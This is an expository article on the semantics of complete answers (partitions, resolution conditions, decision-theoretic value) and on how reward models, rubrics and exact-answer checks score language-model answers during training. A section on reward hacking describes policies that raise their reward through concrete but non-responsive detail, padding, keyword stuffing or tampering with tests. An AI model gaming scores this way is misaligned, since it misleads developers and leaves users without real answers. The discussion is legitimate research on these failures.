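# What counts as a complete answer to numeric, yes/no, timeline and causal questions, and how reward models score it

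## Questions, answers and reward models: the background

A complete answer settles the question it responds to. A "how much" question needs a figure, a "did it" question needs a yes or no, a "when" question needs dates, and a "why" question needs causes. Logicians and linguists have studied complete answers for decades. Developers of language models now need a way to recognize them too, because they score their models' answers during training.

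Suppose a company used to have high staff turnover. An analyst asks its manager how much turnover fell, whether it fell at all, when it fell, and why. The manager gives the same reply to all four questions: "We hired recruiters for every regional office and improved the training for new staff."

The reply is equally detailed all four times. For "why" it is useful because it names two measures that could plausibly keep people in their jobs, although the analyst still has to assume that those measures, and not a weak job market, reduced turnover. For "by how much" it gives no figure, so the analyst still cannot tell whether turnover dropped by one percentage point or by fifteen. For "when" it gives no date for either the hiring or the fall in turnover. For "did it fall?" it is ambiguous. Most listeners would hear a yes, because a manager who lists remedies seems to be explaining a success,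 but companies also hire recruiters when people keep leaving, and the manager has not said which happened.

*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026), a dataset of questions and answers from corporate earnings calls, includes a real exchange in which a manager gives this kind of answer, listing recruiters in every district office and better training. The answer was good in that case because the analyst had asked what the company did to reduce turnover.

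The same words can therefore answer one question but not another, because the two questions have different cores. The question core is the specific piece of information that a question asks for, stated in one sentence. Ma and colleagues distinguish four main kinds of core: quantitative (numeric), binary (yes/no), temporal (timeline) and causal.

| Kind | Question | Question core | A reply that would normally settle it |
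|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | By how much did turnover fall? | The answer must give the size of the fall. | "By eight percentage points." |
| Yes/no | Did turnover fall? | The answer must commit to whether turnover fell. | "Yes." |
| Timeline | When did turnover fall? | The answer must date the fall. | "Between January and June 2025." |
| Causal | Why did turnover fall? | The answer must name what made turnover fall. | "New staff used to quit within weeks, and longer training stopped that." |

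A question's grammar does not reliably indicate the core. "Can you tell us how far turnover fell?" has the form of a yes/no question, but an analyst who got only "yes" would still not know the figure. One turn of speech can also have two cores. In the real exchange, the analyst went on to ask, "Was it the wage increase?", and the manager dealt with both cores by saying no and then listing the recruiters and the training.

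### Completeness, truth, relevance, specificity and length

A complete answer settles the question core by ruling out all but one of the possibilities that the question distinguishes. A partial answer rules out some of them but leaves more than one. Complete answers tend to have several other good qualities, but an answer can be complete without any given one of these, or have it without being complete. Suppose the company's annual staff turnover actually fell from 30% to 22%, and the analyst has asked by how much it fell.

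The answer "By twenty points" is complete but gives the analyst a wrong number, while "It fell" is true but omits the size of the fall. Ma and colleagues draw a similar distinction between deception, which involves false statements, and evasion, in which a speaker seems cooperative but avoids the core of the question. Checking facts is therefore no substitute for checking completeness, since the answer about the recruiters may be accurate in every word and still be incomplete.

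An answer can be relevant without being complete. "By more than five points" is relevant because it bears directly on the question and rules out a small drop, but it is partial because the drop could still be six, eight or fifteen points. Responsiveness, meaning how far a response addresses the question core, therefore comes in degrees. The reply about recruiters is even less responsive, since it concerns turnover but doesn't narrow down the size of the drop.

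Specificity is the amount of concrete detail in a response, whether or not the detail bears on the question. "We hired twelve recruiters in March and extended training to ten days" is highly specific. Its numbers and month make it look more like an answer to "how much" or "when" than a vaguer version would, but the numbers don't measure turnover and the month dates only the hiring. "Eight points" has almost no detail, but it answers the question of how much turnover changed.

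"Eight points" is also two words long, so completeness does not require length. A long answer can still be incomplete, as a medical example in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows. The researchers had trained a language model to satisfy long checklists of medical criteria. Told "My baby has a fever", the model produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case. One of them requires a referral to care that isn't buried in other text. A second model, which the researchers trained on a regrouped version of such checklists, met both criteria in about 5,300 characters. That is still a long reply to a worried parent, so brevity alone can't explain the difference. The parent needs to know what to do now, and can miss that advice even when the reply contains it.

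### How a reward trains a language model

The developers in these experiments used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and score. The language model in training goes by the name of policy. It can already write fluent text when this stage begins, and training then repeats three steps:

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes several responses. They differ because the policy chooses its words partly at random.
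2. A scorer gives each response a number, the reward. The scorer may be a reward model (a model that scores responses), a fixed rule, or a judge, which is a language model with instructions to label or grade a response.
3. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that it becomes more likely to produce the responses with high rewards and less likely to produce those with low ones.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, had a judge score them, and updated the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares each response with the others in its group. For example, if one of four responses to "By how much did turnover fall?" gives the right figure and scores 1, while the other three describe recruiters and score 0, the average is 0.25. The response with the figure is 0.75 above the average and the others are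 0.25 below it, so the update makes the figure more likely and the recruiters less likely. If all four responses described recruiters, they would all score 0, and the model would learn nothing because no response would be above or below the average.

In this procedure, the score is the algorithm's only information about whether a response answered the question. If the scorer had given a 1 for concrete business detail, the same arithmetic would have favored the recruiters. The result therefore depends heavily on where the scores come from, and developers have three main sources.

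Human preference is the oldest of the three in this field. People pick the better of two responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices, usually assuming that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores. The trained model gives each new response a single score, which reflects whatever influenced people's choices, whether completeness, tone or layout.

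Exact-answer checking needs no learned model. A program compares the policy's final answer with a stored correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests instead. This works well for "by how much" questions, where the developer can store an answer such as "eight percentage points", but poorly for "why" questions, because a good explanation can take many forms.

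A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, usually written for one prompt, that a judge uses to grade a response. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and mark each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of their method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. They point out that exact-answer checking is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion.

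Leading laboratories now combine these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using simple rules and test cases to score tasks whose results are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek used rubric-based training data and a generative reward model, which reasons about a response while grading it, instead of a conventional reward model that outputs only a number. The policy also serves as the reward model, so DeepSeek trained the same network to answer and to grade.

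### Reward hacking

A reward stands in for something the developer cares about and cannot measure directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true value of a response y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the reward that the scorer actually pays. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Suppose a scorer favors concrete detail and gives 0.9 to the recruiters reply and 0.3 to "Eight points". If the analyst asked "by how much", the true values are closer to 0 and 1. The gap is then about −0.9 for the recruiters reply, which the scorer overrates, and +0.7 for the figure, which it underrates. Training follows r̃, so the policy drifts toward the recruiters reply. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. It requires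 no intention to deceive, because the update favors whatever scored well, which can include a reply that misses the question.

Each source of scores has its own weakness. According to Wang and colleagues, a policy trained on human preferences can exploit an authoritative tone or neat formatting, because the people who compared responses regularly favored these features. A judge passes its own blind spots on to the policy. Exact-answer checking is largely safer for numeric questions, but it gives a lucky guess of "eight points" the same score as a figure that the policy worked out from the company's records. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, counts the neglect of unmeasured qualities as a form of reward hacking. This form describes the recruiters reply better than more dramatic ones do, such as a model tampering with its tests.

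An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows a gap of this sort before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how a standard rubric reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A policy that dropped the recommendation and named a concrete item would therefore score higher. These were medical answers, so the sizes may not carry over to business questions, but the manager's reply shows the same pattern, in which concrete detail raises the score and leaving out the answer barely lowers it.

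Rubric writers know that models can game their criteria. The template for generating criteria in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a rule that a model should not be able to score well easily through templates, keyword stuffing, excessive length or superficial coverage. The rule is sensible, but it leaves out the hard part, which is specifying what should earn a reward. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) attribute the problem to ordinary language, which makes criteria ambiguous and leaves much unstated, so a policy can satisfy their wording while missing their intent. A padded response can then pass for a complete one, and a response can repeat the rubric's keywords without doing the work the rubric was meant to reward.

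Whoever writes a reward has to specify what counts as an answer to the question, and the policy can exploit any gap in that specification. For "By how much did turnover fall?", the criterion "gives specific information about turnover" would accept an answer about recruiters, and "contains a number" would accept the answer that twelve recruiters were hired in March. "States the fall in percentage points" excludes both answers, but a policy can still meet it by making up a figure.

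## Formal definitions of a complete answer

A definition of a complete answer must describe the possibilities that are open before anyone answers and specify how many of them the answer must remove. Most theories describe these possibilities as possible worlds, each a complete way things could be, with every fact settled. Semanticists, who study linguistic meaning, represent a statement by the set of worlds in which it is true, and a person's information by the set of worlds they cannot rule out. Learning that a statement is true means discarding every world outside its set.

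Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla each got an invitation to a party, and each of them either came or stayed at home. Ignoring all other facts, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds:

nobody, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC

AB is the world in which Ann and Bob came and Carla did not. The statement "Ann came" is the set {A, AB, AC, ABC}. Theories of questions mostly share this setup but differ on how many of the eight worlds an answer to "Who came?" has to rule out.

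### Questions as sets of answers

Charles Hamblin held that knowing what a question means amounts to knowing what counts as an answer to it. In *Questions in Montague English* (1973) he therefore identified a question with the set of its possible answers. "Who came?" becomes a set of three statements, "Ann came", "Bob came" and "Carla came", while a yes/no question becomes a set of two. The three statements overlap, so in world AB two of them are true. Robert van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, takes Hamblin to require only one positive instance, in which case either of the two would do. (Van Rooy also publishes as van Rooij.)

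Lauri Karttunen (1977) kept only the true answers. In AB the question then stands for "Ann came" and "Bob came", and anyone who knows who came must know both. Neither statement is about Carla, so on this account someone can know who came without knowing that Carla stayed at home.

Karttunen's rule leaves out the people who are not dating Mary, because otherwise John could not know who dates her without knowing about people he has never heard of. Van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, replies that this demands too little. Suppose everybody knows that only Alfred and Bill could be dating Mary, and in fact only Alfred is. John knows that Alfred is dating her but has no idea whether Bill is. By Karttunen's rule John knows who dates Mary, which seems wrong. Van Rooy limits the question to the people who matter in the context, so John has to know about Bill but not about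 strangers.

In *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976), Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel let the question determine how complete its answer must be. They define a direct answer as a statement that answers the question completely and adds nothing else. They split a question into a subject, which supplies the candidates, and a request, which sets how many true items the answer must give and, separately, whether it must also claim that its list is complete. "Name someone who came" requests one item and no completeness claim, so "Ann came" is a direct answer. "List everyone who came" requests all the items and the completeness claim, so if only Ann and Bob came, the answer is "Ann and Bob, and nobody else".

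In English, it is often unclear whether a question requests some examples or all of them. In the real earnings call, the manager's answer about recruiters and training fully meets a request for some of the company's measures. It meets a request for all of them only if there were no others and the manager implied this. Belnap and Steel's notation can express both requests, but a listener cannot use it to determine which one a speaker is making.

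### Questions as partitions

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, treat a question as a partition, which is a division of the worlds into cells such that every world falls into exactly one cell. Two worlds share a cell when the question has the same true complete answer in both. Let W be the set of worlds and D the set of people. For "Who came?", two worlds w and v are equivalent when they have the same guest list:

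w ∼ v if and only if, for every d in D, d came in w ⇔ d came in v

The cell of w contains every world equivalent to it, and the question Q is the set of all the cells:

[w] = {v ∈ W : w ∼ v}

Q = {[w] : w ∈ W}

Each of the eight party worlds has a different guest list, so the question has eight cells with one world in each. If the weather could also be rainy or dry, there would be sixteen worlds but still eight cells, each containing one rainy world and one dry world with the same guest list.

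A complete answer picks out one cell. Potts (2007), in *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, measures an answer p by the cells that it leaves open:

Ans(p, Q) = {q ∈ Q : p ∩ q ≠ ∅}

If p leaves exactly one cell, the answer is complete. If p removes at least one cell but leaves more than one, the answer is partial. If p removes no cells, it does not answer the question, however informative it is about other things. Groenendijk and Stokhof count complete answers as a kind of partial answer, but keeping the two separate is clearer.

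| Reply to "Who came?" | Cells removed | Cells left |
|---|---|---|
| "It was raining." | 0 | 8 |
| "If Ann came, Bob came too." | 2 | 6 |
| "Ann came", taken literally | 4 | 4 |
| "Exactly one person came." | 5 | 3 |
| "Ann came", taken as the full list | 7 | 1 |

Taken literally, "Ann came" rules out the four worlds in which Ann stayed at home but leaves open whether Bob and Carla came. Listeners usually assume that a reply to "Who came?" lists everyone who came, and on that exhaustive reading "Ann came" is a complete answer.

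The three theories differ most clearly in world AB, where only Ann and Bob came. Hamblin's rule, as van Rooy reads it, accepts "Ann came", which leaves four worlds. Karttunen's requires "Ann and Bob came", which leaves AB and ABC. The partition theory also requires "Carla did not come", which leaves only AB.

For "By how much did turnover fall?", each cell contains the worlds in which turnover fell by one particular amount. The reply about recruiters rules out no cells, while "By more than five points" rules out the cells for falls of five points or less.

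Potts takes another account of partial answers from the semanticist Henk Zeevat, in which a proper partial answer is a full answer to a weaker question. For example, someone asked which of eight cities Barbara lives in, four of them Russian, might reply that she lives in Russia. The reply leaves four cities open but completely answers "Which country does Barbara live in?" The reply about recruiters does not fit this pattern, because "What did you do about turnover?" is not a weaker version of "By how much did it fall?" An answer to either question can leave the other entirely unresolved. Potts gives the similar case of a student who asks whether there is a quiz today and is told that it is raining. The reply changes the subject, unless everyone knows that quizzes happen on rainy days.

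Background knowledge of this kind is central to Groenendijk and Stokhof's account, because they hold that a person asks a question to fill a gap in his or her information. Let J be the set of worlds that the asker cannot yet rule out. The asker then only needs to choose among the cells that overlap J:

J/Q = {q ∩ J : q ∈ Q and q ∩ J ≠ ∅}

If the asker already knows that Bob and Carla were abroad, J contains only "nobody" and A, and "Ann came" is complete even when taken literally. "Only the host's sister came" is complete if and only if the asker knows that Ann is the host's sister. Now suppose a neighbor wrongly believes that Ann goes wherever Bob goes, and hears a false report that Bob came. If Ann did come, the neighbor then has the true answer about Ann. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that a false statement can give someone a true answer in this way but cannot let that person know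 it.

The theory also ranks answers. An answer p is better than r if p leaves fewer cells, meaning that Ans(p, Q) is a proper subset of Ans(r, Q). If both leave the same cells, the less informative answer is better. "Only Ann came" ranks above "Only Ann came, and it was raining" because, although both are complete, the second adds information that the asker did not request.

The definition of a partial answer excludes some helpful replies to questions with only two cells. For "Did Ann come?", the reply "If Bob came, Ann did" rules out neither yes nor no, so it is not even a partial answer. It can still help, because the asker may be able to find out whether Bob came. Groenendijk and Stokhof call such a reply an indirect answer. It makes the original question depend more on another one, which somebody else may be able to answer. They add the condition that a person could know the answer to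 the new question without already knowing the answer to the original. Without this condition, any informative statement would qualify, however irrelevant. They state it only informally, so the boundary between a helpful hint and an irrelevant remark remains imprecise.

### When one question settles another

One question entails another if every complete answer to it also settles the other. In terms of cells, Q entails R when each cell of Q lies inside a cell of R:

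for every q ∈ Q there is an r ∈ R such that q ⊆ r

"Who came?" entails "Did Ann come?" because each of its eight cells contains a single world, and Ann either came in that world or didn't. The reverse fails because Ann came in four of the eight worlds, so "yes" leaves four possible guest lists. Similarly, "By how much did turnover change?" entails "Did turnover fall?", so a manager who gives the figure answers both questions instead of only the second, as a plain "yes" would.

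Asking questions together means intersecting their cells. The three yes/no questions about Ann, Bob and Carla have two cells each, and intersecting them gives the eight cells of "Who came?" A question can have as few as one cell, which leaves nothing to ask, or as many as one per world, which makes it equivalent to "What is the world like?"

Theories that identify a question with a set of answers have trouble explaining how one question entails another. *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions* (Ciardelli, 2017) gives the example of "What is Alice's phone number?", which entails "Does Alice's phone number end with a 6?" because answering the first also settles the second. The first question's answer set contains full phone numbers, while the second's contains two statements about the last digit. The sets have no members in common, so set inclusion doesn't capture the entailment.

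A defender can define entailment separately, so that one question entails another when each answer to the first implies some answer to the second. But then some questions entail each other and still have different answer sets. "Does Alice live in Canada, in the US, or in California?" has one more answer than "Does Alice live in Canada or in the US?", although the same information settles both. Ciardelli concludes that answer sets can differ even when what the speaker wants to know does not. That seems right for a theory of completeness, which concerns the information that would settle the question.

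In *Question Answering*, ten Cate and Shan used entailment to build an algorithm that answers questions from a body of knowledge. They count a statement as an answer to Q if Q entails the yes/no question whether the statement is true. Such a statement has the same truth value in every world of a given cell. "Everyone came" and "Someone came" both count as answers to "Who came?", although "Someone came" leaves seven cells. "It was raining" doesn't count, because every cell contains both rainy and dry worlds. This tests only relevance, so the algorithm must also look for the most informative statements that pass.

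Ten Cate and Shan proved that a program can test whether a statement answers a question from the statement's form, without examining any possible worlds. The answers to "Who came?" are exactly the statements equivalent to some combination of "Ann came", "Bob came" and so on, and statements about who is identical to whom, using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Everyone must be able to identify the person each name refers to.

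A small case shows how the algorithm works. Suppose the answerer knows only that either Ann and Carla came, or Bob and Carla came.

1. The algorithm splits this knowledge into two branches, one with Ann and Carla and one with Bob and Carla.
2. It adds to both branches the assumption that some person y, whom it has not yet chosen, did not come.
3. It looks for a y that contradicts both branches. Carla does, whereas Ann contradicts only one of them.
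4. It outputs the denial of the assumption: "Carla came."
5. It repeats the search with more assumptions. If neither y nor z came, then choosing Ann for y contradicts one branch and choosing Bob for z contradicts the other, so it outputs "Ann or Bob came."

The two outputs together leave AC, BC and ABC. No better answer follows from what the answerer knows, and it is still only partial.

The algorithm is complete in the logical sense that, for every answer that follows from the knowledge, it eventually produces one at least as informative. It may still never produce a complete answer to the question. A manager who knows only that turnover fell by more than five points can say everything they know and still leave the analyst without an exact figure, so an incomplete answer does not prove evasion.

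A question may have no best answer. Ten Cate and Shan prove this with a short theory that implies there are infinitely many objects. The theory therefore also implies "there are at least two objects", "there are at least three objects" and so on, each stronger than the last. By their definition, all of these count as answers to every question, an odd result of allowing statements about identity. The problem matters more for programmers than for ordinary conversation.

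### Questions that one item settles

Van Rooy considers a tourist who asks, "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" and three possible worlds. In u only the station sells one, in v only the palace does, and in w both do. The partition theory puts each world in its own cell, because the list of sellers differs in all three. "At the station" is true in both u and w, so it leaves two cells open and counts as a partial answer, even though it tells the tourist enough to go and buy a newspaper.

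This is a mention-some question, meaning that one suitable true item is enough to settle it. In w, "at the station" and "at the palace" are both true and each is sufficient, so the question has no single complete answer there. Ciardelli proves that the partition theory can represent a question if and only if the question has a single true complete answer in every world. Belnap called the assumption that all questions are like this the unique-answer fallacy. The assumption also fails for choices such as "What is Alice's phone number, or what is her email address?" and for questions about approximate values, where several overlapping ranges can all be correct. A question with a false presupposition, such as a request for the phone number of someone who has no phone, is easier to handle because the theory only has to leave out the worlds in which the presupposition fails.

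Van Rooy, following Groenendijk and Stokhof, gives two reasons why people's willingness to accept partial answers is not enough to defend the partition theory. First, "John hasn't got a light" is a partial answer to "Who has got a light?", but it doesn't help someone who wants to smoke when several other people are around. Second, "John knows where he can buy an Italian newspaper" is true if John knows one place, so even the description of what he knows has a mention-some meaning.

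In the party example, counting cells cannot distinguish "Ann came" from "Ann did not come", because each removes four of the eight. But only "Ann came" is enough for someone who needs to talk to any one of the guests.

### Resolution conditions

Inquisitive semantics, the approach that Ciardelli defends, starts from the information that settles a question and does not first list its answers. Knowing what a question means is knowing what information would resolve it. The meaning of a question μ is therefore the set Res(μ) of all the information states that do so, where an information state is again a set of worlds. For the newspaper question:

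Res(μ) = {s : s ⊆ {u, w} or s ⊆ {v, w}}

A tourist whose remaining worlds are u and w knows that the station sells the paper, so the question is settled. A tourist whose remaining worlds are u and v knows that exactly one of the two places sells it, but not which. The state {u, v} is therefore not in the set of states that settle the question, even though it is as small as {u, w}. Resolution conditions distinguish these two states, which can't be done by counting worlds or cells.

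A question μ entails a question ν when every state that resolves μ also resolves ν, so Res(μ) is included in Res(ν). Resolving "μ and ν" means resolving both, which gives the intersection of the two sets, and resolving "μ or ν" means resolving at least one, which gives their union. When a question has a unique complete answer in each world, as "Who came?" does on its exhaustive reading, Res(μ) and the partition can each be worked out from the other.

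Whether information settles a question can depend on the whole set of remaining worlds, so comparing worlds in pairs, as the partition theory does, is not enough. A more modest repair, which keeps the pairs but relates two worlds whenever they share some complete answer, fails for this reason. Ciardelli shows this with an example about colors that carries over to the party. If the request is "Name someone who came" and the remaining worlds are AB, BC and AC, any two worlds have a guest in common, so every pair is related. But no guest is common to all three, so a person who can't tell the three apart cannot name anyone.

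Resolution conditions do not distinguish good replies from padded ones. "Alice loves risotto, and her phone number is 06389203" resolves a question about the phone number, but Ciardelli says explicitly that this does not make it an appropriate reply. Inquisitive semantics leaves relevance and style to a theory of conversation. It also gives "Is Alice married?" and "Is Alice unmarried?" the same meaning because the same information resolves both, although "yes" to one means the opposite of "yes" to the other.

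The theory also takes the resolution conditions as given, which is a more serious gap, at least for anyone grading answers. It can represent the newspaper question with either a mention-some or an exhaustive meaning, but it does not explain why a tourist normally intends the mention-some one.

### What the asker needs to decide

Van Rooy proposes that how precise an answer must be depends on what the asker is going to do. If a flight attendant asks a passenger who is about to get off a plane whether she knows where she is, "Helsinki" is a good enough answer, but a taxi driver who asks the same question in the middle of Helsinki needs a more precise one. Similarly, "In Amsterdam" may be enough to answer where someone lives if the asker is choosing between trains to Amsterdam and Utrecht, but not if the asker is trying to deliver a parcel.

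To make this exact, van Rooy borrows from Bayesian decision theory, a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. A decision problem has three parts: the probabilities P that the asker gives to the worlds, the available actions A, and a utility U(a, w) that states how good each action a would be in each world w. The expected utility of an action is its average utility, weighted by probability:

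EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w), summed over all worlds w

After learning an answer C, the asker recalculates with the probabilities conditional on C, which gives EU(a, C). The value of the answer is the improvement in the best available prospect:

UV(C) = max EU(a, C) − max EU(a), with each maximum taken over the actions in A

In an example from *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, a tourist looking for a newspaper can walk north or south. Finding one is worth 2 and not finding one is worth 0.

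| Where the paper is on sale | Probability | Walk north | Walk south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the north | 1/3 | 2 | 0 |
| Only in the south | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| In both | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

Before any answer, each walk has an expected utility of (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 4/3. The answer "You can get one in the north" rules out the southern-only world, so walking north is certain to bring 2. The answer is therefore worth 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. The exhaustive answer "Only in the north" is also worth 2/3, because it guarantees the same utility of 2 and its extra information about the south doesn't help this tourist.

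On this account, an answer is complete if it settles what the asker should do. Formally, an answer C resolves the asker's decision problem if some action is at least as good as every alternative in every world compatible with C. "In the north" meets this condition.

The formula has a peculiarity that matters when scoring answers with it. Van Rooy works through another problem, which he connects to the question of which of two people, C and D, is sick. The problem has three unnamed actions, and each world again has probability 1/3.

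| Who is sick | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Only D | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Without further information, action 2 is best, with an expected utility of 3. If the asker learns that C is sick, "Only D" is ruled out and action 1 becomes best, with an expected utility of 2.5. The formula values this answer at 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, even though it lets the asker avoid action 2, whose expected utility is now only 1. Van Rooy also discusses a standard alternative, the value of sample information, which compares the new best action with the old choice under the new information. This gives 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

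The alternative, the value of sample information, is 0 for an answer that only confirms the asker's current choice. If the asker learns that only D is sick, action 2 remains best and now brings 7. The formula for UV gives this answer a value of 4, but the value of sample information is 0 because the answer changes no decision. UV instead gives lower scores to answers that are bad news. Averaged over all the answers to a yes/no question such as "Is C sick?", the two measures agree (both give 1 here), but the choice between them matters when grading a single answer because their scores can differ.

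In the same table, the exhaustive reading of "Who is sick?" has an expected value of 2, and the mention-some reading has 1.5, averaged over the two ways a person might reply when both are sick. Van Rooy shows that, under ordinary conditions, the mention-some reading is never worth more than the exhaustive one. He proposes that listeners choose the mention-some reading exactly when the two are worth the same, because naming one item takes less effort. This explains why one shop is enough for the tourist, while a doctor may want a full list of patients.

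A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell connects this account to partitions by showing that partition question A entails partition question B exactly when A's expected value is at least as high as B's in every decision problem. An exhaustive answer is therefore the safe choice when the answerer doesn't know why the asker wants the information, though a shorter answer can be just as good if the answerer knows the purpose.

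The dependence on purpose is also the theory's main weakness. The answerer has to guess the asker's probabilities and preferences, and a wrong guess changes what counts as complete. A reply can also settle the decision without addressing the question, as van Rooy concedes in a footnote. Suppose the analyst wants the turnover figure to decide whether to sell the company's shares, and the manager replies that a buyer has just agreed to pay double the market price for all of them. The analyst now knows what to do but not how far turnover fell. Van Rooy suggests requiring the answer to be about the question as well, which brings back a test of relevance like ten Cate and Shan's.

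Identity questions raise a different problem. "Who is Muhammad Ali?" may call for pointing him out at a party and for naming his boxing title in a quiz, and neither answer is a coarser version of the other. Van Rooy therefore concludes that the decision problem helps determine what the question means, as well as how much of an answer is enough. Others derive the same readings from conversation itself. Benz, in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, uses a game in which asker and answerer want the same outcome, and Dekker, in *Mention Some of All*, starts from what speakers can infer about each other's beliefs and intentions.

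### Questions that fix no single partition

All of these definitions assume that the question is clear, but many questions are underspecified. Their wording allows several interpretations, and the information needed to choose between them is missing. "By how much did turnover fall?" might concern all departures or only resignations, and the past year or the past quarter. Each interpretation has its own partition, and an answer can pick one cell in one partition while leaving several open in another. A mention-some question is different because what it asks is clear, and any one of several items would answer it.

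Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle tested how far such questions distort the measured ability of language models. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) distinguishes four sources of the problem. A question can lack a necessary part ("What's the capital?") or contain a name that several things share ("the Giants", which may be a football or a baseball team). It can leave the perspective open, for example by asking when a war broke out without specifying whether politically or militarily. It can also rely on an unstated standard, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

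The researchers collected 3,824 questions from four benchmarks, which are test sets with stored reference answers. A language model sorted the questions into fully specified and underspecified ones. It classed 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, as underspecified, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. These shares are approximate, because the classifier agreed with expert labels on only 77% of a separate set of 150 questions. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, did significantly worse on the underspecified questions in every benchmark.

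Such questions might simply be harder, so the researchers had the same two models rewrite them while keeping the reference answers fixed. Each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten. The classifier labeled 72% to 86% of the rewritten questions as fully specified. The table gives percentage scores before and after rewriting. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference, while the judge compares their content.

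| Benchmark | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, judge | Gemini, F1 | Gemini, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

Fifteen of the sixteen scores rose. The exception was Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA, although its judge score on that dataset also rose. But the rewriter had access to the reference answer and instructions to write a question that this answer would settle without dispute, so it could add hints as well as remove ambiguity. Nobody checked the rewritten questions by hand. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the gains as an upper bound on the effect of underspecification.

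When asked their title question, about the richest club in the championship, GPT-4o named Leicester City. The benchmark counted this as an error because the reference answer was Manchester City. When the question was rewritten to ask which Premier League club had the highest revenue, the model's answer matched the reference. But England's second division is also called the Championship, and Leicester City has recently played there, so the original answer may have been reasonable under a reading the benchmark's annotators did not have in mind.

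The same mismatch can affect training. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, warns that a model may lose reward for a plausible answer only because the annotators recorded a different one. If turnover fell from 30% to 22%, both "by eight percentage points" and "by 27 percent" are correct. A program that has stored only "eight percentage points" would score "27 percent" as 0.

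## Complete answers to numeric questions

The cells of a numeric question are the possible values on a scale. To pick out one cell, an answer must specify the value, the unit, the period it covers and the base of comparison. The question or context often supplies some of these, so "eight points" can be a complete answer. If the answer omits a detail that neither supplies, even a precise-looking number can leave several cells open.

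Suppose another company's annual turnover was 40% in 2022 and 30% in 2024, and its manager says in 2025 that "turnover fell 30%". Speakers often say "percent" when they mean percentage points, and the manager hasn't said which year the comparison starts from.

| Starting rate | If turnover fell by 30 percent | If turnover fell by 30 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% in 2022 | It is now 28% | It is now 10% |
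| 30% in 2024 | It is now 21% | It is now 0% |

The analyst can rule out the zero, because some people always leave, but three possibilities remain. "Turnover" might also mean the number of people who left. If the company had 1,000 staff and 300 departures in 2024, and then 700 staff and 210 departures, departures fell by 30% while the rate stayed at 30%. The manager's statement would be true even though the company was no better at keeping people.

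The word "amount" is similarly flexible. Alonso-Ovalle and Schwarz point out in *On the natural language metaphysics of amounts* that the amount of nuts someone ate can be 50 grams, half a cup or ten, and only the unit shows whether the speaker means weight, volume or count. "Number" always calls for a count, so "How many people left?" is less ambiguous than "How much did turnover fall?"

Two different figures can be equally good answers when the reader knows the base. If the reader knows that turnover started at 30%, "by eight percentage points" and "by 27 percent" give the same answer. Without that base, "by 27 percent" could also describe a fall from 60% to 44%, which is sixteen points.

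### The most informative true answer

Something that fell by eight points also fell by five, so "by five points" is literally true but still a bad answer. Semanticists explain this by requiring the most informative true answer, the one that implies all the other true answers.

The complete answer to a numeric question is sometimes the largest true number and sometimes the smallest. If John read five books, he also read four and three, and the right answer to "How many books did John read?" is five. Hotze Rullmann originally proposed a simpler rule that requires the largest true number. But Beck and Rullmann (1996), in *Degree Questions, Maximal Informativeness, and Exhaustivity*, found that this rule fails for "How many eggs are sufficient to bake this cake?" If three eggs are sufficient, then so are four, five and six, so there is no largest sufficient number, and the cook wants to know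 the smallest.

One definition covers both cases. Let Q(w) be the set of simple answers that are true in world w, such as "three eggs are sufficient" and "four eggs are sufficient". The most informative answer is their intersection, which contains the worlds where all of them are true:

Ans(Q, w) = ⋂ Q(w)

If three eggs are sufficient, four are too, so the intersection of all the true answers about eggs is "three eggs are sufficient". For books, an answer with a larger number implies those with smaller numbers, so the intersection is "John read five books".

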